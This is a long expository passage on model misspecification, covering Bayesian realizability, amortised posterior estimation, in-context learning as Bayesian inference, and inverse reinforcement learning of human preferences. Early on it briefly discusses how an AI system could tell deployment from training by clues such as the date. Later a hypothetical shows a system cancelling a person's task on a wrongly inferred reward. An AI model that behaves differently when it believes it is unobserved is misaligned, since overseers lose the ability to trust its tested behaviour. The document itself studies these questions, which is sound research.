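Others reply that realizability in a Bayesian setting requires more than the truth being in the class, because the error bounds depend on the truth's prior probability. Suppose the true process is deterministic and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The learner gives the actual sequence of outcomes a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so its total log loss, in training and afterwards, is at most 100 bits. It can therefore give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, whereas no such limit exists if the truth is outside the class.

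But the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a prior probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ and agrees with the truth for a million training steps, and ignore all other hypotheses. The odds stay at 1,024 to one in its favour. When the two first disagree, the learner gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.1%. That is a loss of 10 bits, well within the bound, and a learner that keeps updating will never make that mistake again. A network whose weights are fixed after training could repeat it indefinitely, and in some uses even one such error would be unacceptable.

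Defenders of the assumption add that one may treat the truth as a random draw from the prior. If training environments are drawn from the same prior, a model cannot distinguish training from deployment. If 1,000 independent test environments then produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. One proposal is to train a system entirely on synthetic environments drawn from a prior that favours simple ones.

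Critics accept the logic but doubt that it applies to any competitive AI system. Such systems learn from real text and interact with the world, so they could recognise deployment from clues such as the date. Defenders of the argument reply that this is an objection to the assumption of realizability, since the real environment would then not be drawn from the training prior.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mean different things by a well-specified model. If the model class only has to contain the truth, the total number of errors is limited, but a serious one can still occur after training. Such errors are rare under the much stronger assumption that the world is a typical draw from the prior. The usual prior for a neural network violates this assumption even for handwritten digits, since in a typical draw from it the blank border of the image would affect the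 label.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to test whether a model class contains a good solution is to fit it to labelled data from both distributions and measure the error on held-out examples from each. In the earlier example of lines fitted to y = x², a different line fits each of the two ranges well. The best single line for an even mixture of the ranges has an average squared error of 0.34, about 60 times the error of the best line for either range alone, so the class is misspecified for the two ranges together. If some model in the class does well on both distributions, as the third classifier does on the altered MNIST images, the failure must come from the prior, the training procedure or the training data.

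A good result on this test is more informative than a bad one, because training may fail to find a good member of the model class even when one exists. Large networks will probably often pass, which would be evidence against a limited model class as the main cause of their failures but would not rule out a wrong noise model.

Adding more data from the original distribution does little to separate the explanations, because it neither helps a line follow a curve nor constrains the weight of a dead pixel. A small number of examples from the new distribution is more informative. Suppose a dead pixel's weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 in a linear model with noise of standard deviation 1. A hundred examples with the pixel at 1 reduce the weight's standard deviation to 0.1, even if they are only 1% of the training set. But the line fitted to y = x² still did badly on the new range when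 1% of its training inputs came from there, and a larger sample with the same proportions would not have helped.

Another experiment changes the prior or the random seed while keeping the model class and the data fixed. If the class is misspecified and has a single best member, its errors should barely change. Large changes, such as those the EmpCov prior produced under noise, suggest that the data did not determine the predictions under shift.

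Researchers can also check whether networks drawn from the posterior disagree on the inputs where their averaged prediction fails. Strong disagreement suggests that the posterior has not contracted, whereas a misspecified model class would produce a confident error that the networks share. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a prior can also make every plausible network rely on the same spurious feature.

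## Networks that learn Bayesian inference and meet data outside their assumptions

In amortised inference, a neural network outputs a posterior over the parameters of a scientific model, rather than having a posterior over its own weights like the Bayesian networks in the last two sections. Researchers train the network on many simulated datasets, which is slow, but it can then return a posterior for any new dataset in one pass. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project that analysed more than a million datasets this way, which would have taken years with ordinary sampling.

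### Training on simulated data

The usual version, neural posterior estimation, has three steps:

1. Draw a parameter setting θ from the prior.
2. Run a simulator with that setting to produce a dataset x.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a network to output a distribution q(θ | x) that gives high density to the θ behind each x.

The loss for each pair is −log q(θ | x). Its average over all simulated pairs is smallest when q equals the exact posterior. The method doesn't need a formula for the likelihood, so it suits models that exist only as computer programs, such as epidemic simulations.

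The network's training loss is averaged only over datasets that the simulator produces, so a real dataset that the simulator would almost never produce is out-of-distribution for the network. Such a dataset may also indicate that the simulator is wrong, so misspecification and unfamiliar input often occur together. Misspecification causes simulator error, the gap between the exact posterior under the simulator and the truth, while unfamiliar input causes network error, the gap between the network's posterior and the exact one.

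Suppose a simulator draws a mean from a standard Gaussian prior and then produces 100 measurements around it with a standard deviation of 1. The exact posterior is a Gaussian centred on 0.99 times the sample mean, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a real dataset has a sample mean of 10, the exact posterior is centred on 9.9, which is sensible. But even a million simulated datasets would include hardly any with a sample mean above 5. A network whose estimate of the posterior mean levels off at 5 would have almost no extra training loss, yet on this dataset network error alone would put its estimate 49 posterior standard deviations below the exact posterior mean.

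Now suppose the real measurements have a standard deviation of 3 and a sample mean of 0.5. A network that uses only the sample mean returns the exact posterior, because 0.5 is similar to values in its training data. But that posterior assumes a standard deviation of 1, so it is far too narrow, as in the earlier example of a single Gaussian fitted to two groups. This is simulator error, which better training would not reduce.

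Schmitt and colleagues call a simulator misspecified if the datasets it produces, averaged over the prior, differ from real ones by more than a chosen amount. This definition is broader than the one used earlier because it also covers a simulator with the right likelihood and a bad prior. Including the prior makes sense here because it determines the training set. Enough measurements can outweigh a low prior density in exact updating, but they cannot help a network that has never been trained on anything similar.

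### Distance in summary space

In many of these systems, a summary network compresses each dataset into a few numbers, and an inference network turns those numbers into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard Gaussian distribution. If the summaries of real datasets don't look like draws from that distribution, the simulator is probably wrong in some way.

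They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two distributions P and Q and a similarity function k, it is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. It compares the similarity within each distribution to the similarity between them. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 have an MMD² of 0.18 if their means are one unit apart and 0.90 if they are three units apart. The value levels off at about 1.15, however far apart the means are. To decide when to raise an alarm, Schmitt and colleagues compute the distance for many batches of simulated data and use the value that only 5% of them exceed.

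Their simplest experiment estimates the mean of two-dimensional Gaussian data from 100 observations per dataset. The researchers trained the network with a standard Gaussian prior and standard Gaussian noise. They then tested it on data that departed increasingly from these assumptions, by shifting or rescaling the prior, changing the variance of the observations, or replacing a fraction of the observations with draws from a skewed distribution. This model has a formula for the exact posterior, so they could compare the network's posterior mean with the exact one. The difference was small when the test data matched the training model, and it generally grew with the departure.

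Two summaries are enough to estimate two means. With two, the MMD rose when the prior was wrong but not when the variance or the noise was wrong. The posterior error also stayed fairly small when the variance or the noise was wrong. With four summaries, the MMD rose in every case, but the posterior error was also larger when the variance or the noise was wrong.

The example with a standard deviation of 3 suggests why. In training, the sample standard deviation of 100 measurements is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2. If a spare summary responds to it, that summary barely varies during training, much like the dead pixels in the previous section, so training does little to teach the inference network to ignore it. A standard deviation of 3 then sets off the alarm and distorts the posterior. A network with no spare summary avoids the distortion, but it gives no warning that the exact posterior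 is far too narrow.

Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model of reaction times with five parameters. They contaminated 10% of the observations with fast guesses, slow responses or both. Their reference was a posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo under the same wrong model, so the comparison measures only network error. Both columns below are MMD values:

| Test data | Error of the network's posterior | Distance in summary space |
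|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The distance ranks these four cases correctly, but it did less well in an experiment with handwritten digits. Networks trained to infer the writing style of the digits 0 to 4 had an error of 0.11 on those digits and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the digits 5 to 9. The distance rose for every new digit, but the 9s had the largest distance and the smallest error of the five. In a version where the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles of the familiar digits had a distance of only 0.17, against 2.5 for the 9s, but a larger error (0.90 against 0.69). The distance is therefore more useful for detecting data outside the network's assumptions than for estimating how wrong the posterior is.

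The test can also miss misspecification. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to German COVID-19 data from March and April 2020, found nothing unusual and concluded that their epidemic model was well-specified for that period. But with a single time series, the test had only a 63% chance of detecting data from a simulated epidemic that lacked the model's "carrier" group. The chance was close to 100% with five series, but only one was available for Germany.

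### Robust versions and their costs

Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, divide network error into error from too little training near the observed dataset and error from extrapolating beyond anything the simulator produces. To reduce the first, they give more weight to simulations that resemble the observed dataset. This can matter a lot with a broad prior. They cite a model of a nerve cell in which 99.98% of the simulations drawn from the prior contained undefined features.

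Like importance weighting, this cannot help if the simulator never produces data close to the real data. Kelly and colleagues therefore also let each observed summary differ from the simulated one by an error that is usually tiny but occasionally large. In the example with a standard deviation of 3, the method would treat that value as an error and replace it with something near 1. The network would then return roughly the exact posterior, which removes the network's error, but the intervals would still be too narrow because the simulator is wrong.

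The method reportedly had better accuracy and calibration than standard methods in two synthetic examples and one real one. However, the training focuses on a single observed dataset and the correction requires Monte Carlo sampling, so someone with a million datasets would lose most of the benefit of amortisation.

In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) leave the trained network unchanged and adjust its input. They train a second model to predict individual observations from a summary of the data. When a new dataset arrives, they search for the summary whose predicted observations are closest to the real ones in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and give that summary to the original network.

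This limits the effect of outliers because the MMD levels off as they move further away. Suppose 80% of the measurements come from a standard Gaussian and 20% from the same Gaussian shifted by 8 units. The sample mean is then 1.6, and a posterior based on it would concentrate there. With the similarity function above, the single Gaussian closest to the data in MMD is centred less than 0.0001 from zero. This method also reduces simulator error, unlike Kelly and colleagues' correction in the earlier example, since even the exact posterior under the Gaussian model would be near 1.6.

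Khoo and colleagues ran experiments with 100 observations per dataset, replacing up to half of the observations with outliers. Their method was generally more robust than the alternatives for Gaussian data, though it could deteriorate when the share of outliers was high. It also improved estimates of a molecule's shape from microscope images when some of the images were pure noise. In an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting, a rival method with an explicit error model did better. Khoo and colleagues apply their correction only after a separate test detects a problem. In the Gaussian experiment, this test missed some smaller shifts, so the resulting errors were not corrected.

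A network can also err when its simulator is correct. Astronomers often draw simulation parameters uniformly from a box, and a network trained this way does badly near the box's edges. In *Don't Cut Corners*, Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026) therefore place some simulations outside the box. They tested a point near a corner of a two-dimensional box, using a Gaussian prior that extends beyond it. A classifier distinguished the ordinary network's posterior samples from exact ones with 73% accuracy, where 50% would mean no detectable difference. With simulations beyond the box, accuracy fell to 56–58%, depending on how they spread the extra points.

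When the number of simulations is fixed, each one run outside the box leaves one fewer inside. At the same padding width, 36% of the simulations fall outside a two-dimensional box, 59% outside a four-dimensional one and 93% outside a twelve-dimensional one. The padded networks still did better throughout the four-dimensional box, but as the number of dimensions grows, too few simulations eventually remain inside. Padding widens the range of parameters, so it can't help with data that no parameter setting would produce.

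Networks trained on synthetic data do not always make large errors on real data. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trains a network on synthetic datasets and compares its posterior samples with reference samples. The score is 0.5 if the two sets of samples are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. In one test with mixtures of Gaussians, the network scored 0.55 on synthetic datasets and only slightly worse, 0.61, on real ones. A flexible form of variational inference scored 0.95 on synthetic datasets and 0.85 on real ones.

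### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

That network was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text they receive, without changing their weights. This is called in-context learning. It resembles amortised inference because a network with fixed weights maps a small dataset to predictions in one pass, but the training text takes the place of a designed simulator and prior.

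In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines how its words follow one another. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly then responds to a prompt with the posterior predictive distribution, which here averages over concepts rather than parameter settings.

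In one example, a prompt gives Albert Einstein's and Mahatma Gandhi's nationalities and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The two completed sentences raise the posterior probability of the biography concept, which makes "Polish" the likely continuation.

Such a prompt is unusual text because it jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name, whereas a biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues prove that the posterior can still settle on the right concept if each example adds more evidence about the concept than the odd transitions can remove. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the odd transition that comes with it removes at most 1. Five examples then favour the right concept by at least 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to one.

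The proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of training concepts, which Xie and colleagues call well-specification. To test this assumption, they trained networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy increased with the number of examples when the prompts came from those concepts, but in-context learning failed when they came from five new random concepts. This fits the Bayesian account, although training on five concepts puts little pressure on a network to learn anything more general.

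Their results also show that a low training loss does not fully determine what a network does with a prompt. On one version of the text, their largest transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%.

More recent work supports the Bayesian account for familiar tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a trained transformer with the exact Bayesian predictor on 1,000 test prompts and finds an average gap below 0.01. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes how a network might do this calculation. For memorised tasks, the network's internal state encodes a posterior weight for each task, and later layers can use these weights to average the tasks' predictions. The paper proves that two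 further transformer blocks are enough to do this averaging, but not that training must produce such blocks.

### Prompts that no training task explains

If a transformer still follows Bayes' rule on a prompt that no training task explains, its posterior should concentrate on the closest task, as any misspecified model's posterior would. *A Research Question*, an online research note, gives an example in which every training sequence uses two symbols, and the first symbol has a frequency of either 1/3 or 2/3. In the test sequence, that symbol has a frequency of 1/2.

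This is the earlier problem of a fair coin with two candidate frequencies, both wrong. After 10,000 symbols, the log-odds here have a standard deviation of 69, so an exact Bayesian predictor would usually be almost certain of one of them. Its log loss would be about 0.75 nats per symbol, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that kept the two candidates equally likely and so gave each symbol probability 1/2.

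But training barely constrains what a transformer does on such a sequence, because a sequence of 1,000 symbols with exactly 500 of each has a probability of around 10⁻²⁷ in training. Two transformers could fit the training data equally well even if only one of them followed Bayes' rule on this sequence. The note therefore leaves open whether a real transformer would do better than Bayes, match it or produce nonsense.

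In a more extreme case, the prompt has probability zero under every training task. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined and the Bayesian account makes no prediction.

### New regression tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested what transformers do with new tasks. Each task was a linear regression with eight coefficients, w, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples of the form

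y = w·x + noise,

where the noise had a variance of 0.25. The researchers drew a fixed list of M coefficient vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and trained a transformer only on prompts from those M tasks. They then tested it on new vectors from the same Gaussian.

Two exact Bayesian predictors served as comparisons for the trained network. The first uses the M training tasks as its prior and averages their coefficients, weighting each task by its likelihood given the examples in the prompt. This task-list predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The second uses the full Gaussian as its prior, which makes it ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

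For example, suppose each task has a single coefficient w, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and a prompt comes from w = 2.2. After 16 examples, the odds that the task-list predictor assigns to 3 over 1 are typically around 10¹¹ to one, so it predicts as if w were 3. Ridge regression estimates w at about 2.17. The task list is misspecified for this prompt because it excludes w = 2.2, which the Gaussian prior behind ridge regression covers.

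With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the task-list predictor, close to optimal on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the task-list predictor, though its training loss was somewhat above the minimum. With 32,768 training tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

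Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training on the same list made the transformer more like the task-list predictor. Above the threshold, more training prompts per task made it more like ridge regression, even though the task-list predictor has the lowest training loss.

To test whether longer lists simply needed more training, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as long. With short lists, it first approached ridge regression, then moved towards the task-list predictor. This turning point came later for longer lists, roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks in the list. For lists of more than about 1,000 tasks, no turning point appeared, although this trend predicted one within the training time, and the threshold didn't change. This is good evidence against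 simple undertraining, but it can't exclude a much later turning point.

The transformer may instead have memorised the task list imprecisely. The researchers tested this by comparing it with a predictor that replaced each task in the list with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better.

Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, so it could follow the task-list predictor for longer lists, but widening the standard transformer made no difference. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. Training plausibly finds ridge regression, which is a single procedure for every task, more easily than a procedure that compares the prompt with tens of thousands of stored tasks.

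This behaviour is "non-Bayesian", as the paper's title calls it, only relative to the list of training tasks. Ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior. When the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the transformer again approached the best predictor for that distribution. It behaved as if it had inferred the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. The new tasks were also linear regressions with the same kind of noise, and differed from the training tasks only in their coefficients.

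*Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that transformers also learned entire function classes absent from training. This required a very small number of training classes, and the transformers again had to depart from the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution. The paper also describes "forgetting", in which a transformer first generalises to the full range of tasks, then loses this ability as training continues. Raventós and colleagues' transformers did the same when trained on short task lists. How well a network handles new tasks can therefore depend on when training stops.

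### Rules in new combinations

*Transcending Bayesian Inference*, an ICLR 2025 workshop paper, examines the same question with rules instead of regression coefficients. The researchers trained transformers on a mixture of sources, so that Bayesian inference over the sources was the best strategy for ordinary prompts. They then gave the transformers prompts for which the mixture was misspecified. The transformers could combine rules in new ways, even for prompts where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. The researchers propose that the transformers had learned general algorithms as well as the training mixture.

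The approach builds on work by Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Modeling* studies formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by several rules at once, and tests how a model continues a prompt that breaks at least one rule. For example, suppose that every training string has all its a's before its b's and equal numbers of each. A prompt that begins with "ba" breaks the rule about order. No training string begins this way, so exact inference over the training strings gives no prediction for the next letter. But a model that has learned the rule about numbers separately can still finish with as many a's as b's.

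Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) report a second difference in a closely related workshop paper, *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*. On unfamiliar prompts, their transformers were less likely than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single source. The researchers compare this to a tempered posterior with a learning rate below 1. In the example with two symbols, a transformer of this kind would do better than Bayes' rule by continuing to give weight to both frequencies.

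*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer trained on a family of estimation problems. The transformer closely matched the exact Bayesian estimator on problems like those in training, but it behaved like a tempered posterior when the input was longer than any in training. Suppose such a transformer gave a long input only as much total weight as a training input of 100 symbols. In the two-symbol example, the standard deviation of the log-odds after 10,000 symbols would then be 0.69 instead of 69, so the transformer would usually remain undecided. A real transformer may not reduce the weight this strongly.

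Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain all of this behaviour. The restriction to training data matters because a Bayesian learner whose prior treats the rule about order and the rule about numbers as separate hypotheses could also finish the string that begins with "ba". The idealised Bayesian predictor can have an undefined posterior, but a transformer always produces some prediction because its softmax gives every possible next token a positive probability. The experiments were small, and they show that transformers can combine rules in this way, not how often large language models do.

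### Why a network need not share the failures of Bayes' rule

A transformer that learns in context can be wrong at two levels, because training fits its weights to a large set of sequences and the transformer infers a task within each sequence. For a new task, the list of training tasks is a misspecified class, and exact inference over that list would fail much as a straight line fails on a curve. But a transformer does exact inference over the list only if its weights fit the training distribution as well as possible. Above the task-diversity threshold, Raventós and colleagues' transformers did not fit it that well, and this imperfect fit allowed them to solve new tasks.

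A network trained to imitate Bayesian inference therefore need not have the same failures. It can also fail where Bayesian inference succeeds, as in the example where a network's output levels off at 5 while the exact posterior is near 9.9. The training loss determines the network's behaviour only on inputs like those in training. On other inputs, its behaviour depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training.

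This makes the misspecification explanation harder to apply to such networks, because researchers cannot identify the relevant model class from the training tasks alone and have to infer it from the network's behaviour. For Raventós and colleagues' transformers, the comparison with ridge regression suggests the class of all linear functions. If that is right, the transformers should fit a straight line to a prompt whose examples follow a curve, and further examples should not remove the error. Raventós and colleagues did not test such prompts, and the results in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning* give some reason to doubt the prediction.

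Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are, so nobody can yet say whether a language model's training data is above or below such a threshold of task diversity.

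## Inferring hidden quantities such as human preferences from a wrong model

Sometimes the quantity of interest never appears in the data, as when an economist infers a customer's preferences from purchases or an engineer infers a driver's aims from the steering. Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict the observed data well without having inferred such a hidden quantity correctly.

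Suppose an input x influences a hidden quantity z, which then influences an observed output y. The model's prediction for y is

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z, x) p(z | x) dz.

Training compares only the left side with data. If the whole model is well-specified, then under some technical conditions, plenty of data will also lead to the right distribution for z. If the model is misspecified, both factors on the right can be wrong and still combine into good predictions of y, so a variable z labeled "the utility function" may not match anyone's actual utility.

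### Drink purchases without the weather

Steinhardt's example is a model of which drink a customer buys. Customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature.

Suppose half the days are warm. Let d be the utility of iced tea minus that of hot tea, which is 2 on warm days and −2 on cool days. A customer buys iced tea with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 88% on warm days, 12% on cool days and 50% overall. A model without the weather can absorb the gap in several ways:

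- It may move the two utilities together and infer that d is zero, so that customers don't care which drink they get.
- It may become less certain about d and infer, for example, that half the customers always have d = 2 and the other half always have d = −2. With one purchase per customer, this fits exactly as well as indifference.
- It may credit something that happens to go with warm weather. If the shop discounts all drinks on 80% of warm days and 20% of cool days, customers buy iced tea 73% of the time on discount days and 27% of the time on other days. The model then infers that a discount raises d by about 2, when the true effect is zero.

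A held-out test at the same shop would not reveal the third error, because customers do buy iced tea on 73% of discount days. As in the earlier example of rainfall and fertiliser, the model describes the observed relation exactly, and only its account of utility is wrong. If the shop offers the discount on every cool day of the winter, the model predicts that customers will buy iced tea on 73% of those days, but they will buy it on only 12%.

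In Steinhardt's more serious example, officials designing timber auctions need to know the bidders' utilities to predict bids under different rules.

If designers know which context matters, they can add it to the model. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) does this for robots. Its model keeps a person's preferences fixed and lets the context change how much each feature counts, so distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot. In a 12-person study, participants managed to teach the system their own preferences. The approach helps less when designers overlook a relevant context.

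### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores the steps the person takes. Some AI safety researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, have proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

The learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward function leads to a policy (the probability of each action in each situation). It then looks for a reward function that would produce the observed policy under this rule. The simplest rule is that people always act optimally. Another common one, Boltzmann rationality, gives an action a a probability proportional to

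exp(β Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted. A higher β means more consistent choices. A third rule, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward off against randomness in their actions. Human behaviour follows none of these rules exactly.

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner with a wrong model of a person's beliefs or actions can infer the wrong preferences. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

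Biases cause similar errors. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The task becomes slightly less worthwhile with each day of delay, so a rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people who discount hyperbolically often do. Suppose she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, the work has a value of −1 to her, and a reward of 2.4 arrives the day after she does it. Working today is worth −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so she waits. She makes the same choice every day until the deadline, when she works because the only alternative is to get nothing.

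Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners on a simulation of this kind. After Alice had waited six days, the learner that assumed noisy optimal choice was very confident that she didn't care about the task, while the one that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of this. A system that acted on the first learner's conclusion might cancel the task on day seven.

Long plans make it easier for a wrong model of someone's preferences to predict their actions better than a more accurate one. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they simply enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong for some other reason predicts only 98%. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the right model to make up the difference by predicting finer details of how the person works,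 but they note that simple word-sequence models long predicted text better than models based on grammatical trees, contrary to what linguistic theory suggested.

### Errors that leave the inferred reward usable

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) determines which errors in the behavioural model are harmless by two standards when data are unlimited. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

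| Assumed behaviour | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose three drinks are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a customer, who picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, respectively. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that the first drink is the best, but it ranks the third above the second. This error does no harm until the first drink sells out. A system acting on the inferred reward would then serve the third drink instead of the second.

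A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour under the learner's assumptions. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error contributes a factor of 0.01 and a 50% error a factor of 0.25.

### Small errors that ruin it

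*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate need not lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking and 0.5 is typical of unrelated rewards. For the three standard behavioural models, any error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions on the environment, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

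Suppose a plan yields −92 now and 100 one step later, and skipping it yields 0. With a discount factor of 0.95 the plan is worth 95 − 92 = 3, and with a factor of 0.9 it is worth −2. If someone's considered view corresponds to 0.95 but they act on 0.9, they skip the plan. A learner that assumes 0.95 then infers that they are better off without it. The factors can be much closer if the payoffs are larger. With factors of 0.95 and 0.949, payoffs of −94,950 now and 100,000 one step later produce the same reversal.

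Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to a reversal of the reward, in any behavioural model where the policy varies continuously with the reward. The proof uses people who are almost indifferent, such as a Boltzmann-rational person with a tiny reward, who acts almost at random and would still do so if the reward had the opposite sign. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concede that real people are unlikely to have such rewards. Requiring large reward values doesn't exclude these cases, because a reward function can contain large terms that cancel out in every comparison between policies.

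All of these are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also construct a small bias that causes a huge error, but it works by distorting behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They then prove that, under an extra assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

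(2/c) × (average KL divergence from the person's policy to the assumed one).

The constant c comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

The simulated people misjudged the environment, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. The reward error grew no faster than the divergence between the policies. Another experiment recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error fell as the learner's model was moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. In each of these experiments, though, the unknown reward depended on a single number, such as the position of the landing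 pad, and inferring a full reward function leaves much more room for error.

Skalse and Abate object that close parameters do not guarantee a usable reward, since a tiny reward and its negative are close but lead to opposite behaviour. The disagreement arises partly because Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, which rules out arbitrarily high stakes like those in the discounting example.

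In experiments reported in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), ordinary biases reduced the learner's accuracy far more when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew about the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away to notice. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the learner concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

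Recent work finds further gaps in the standard models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most methods assume the person's policy is fixed, although people often improve while the learner watches. Other systems learn from people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour. These systems usually assume that people prefer the one with the higher total reward, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that this doesn't match human judgments. Regret, or how far each piece falls short of the best possible behaviour, predicts those judgments better.

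### Why the failure appears under shift

A wrong reward can explain the recorded behaviour perfectly, so its errors may appear only when a system uses it in a new environment. New environments are also the main reason to infer a reward. As Hong and colleagues note, someone who knew that the environment would stay the same could copy the person's policy instead. They add that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so no one can bound performance without knowing something about the new environment.

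Skalse and Abate give an example with a slippery floor. A person who tries to step right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both functions give the matching moves to the left the same rewards with the signs reversed, every action on the slippery floor has the same expected reward under both, so behaviour recorded there cannot distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function gives a higher reward for going right and the second for going left.

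Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard behavioural models, even if correct, can guarantee the right optimal policies once the discount rate or the effects of actions change. If the model is correct, the failure is a case of underspecification. A wrong model adds to the problem because it can exclude the true reward from the candidates.

A system that acts on an inferred reward partly determines which situations it encounters. It looks for the plan with the highest inferred reward, and that plan may rank first because the learner overestimated its reward. The recorded behaviour provides little evidence about such plans if the person never tried anything like them.

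### Prediction in many counterfactual settings

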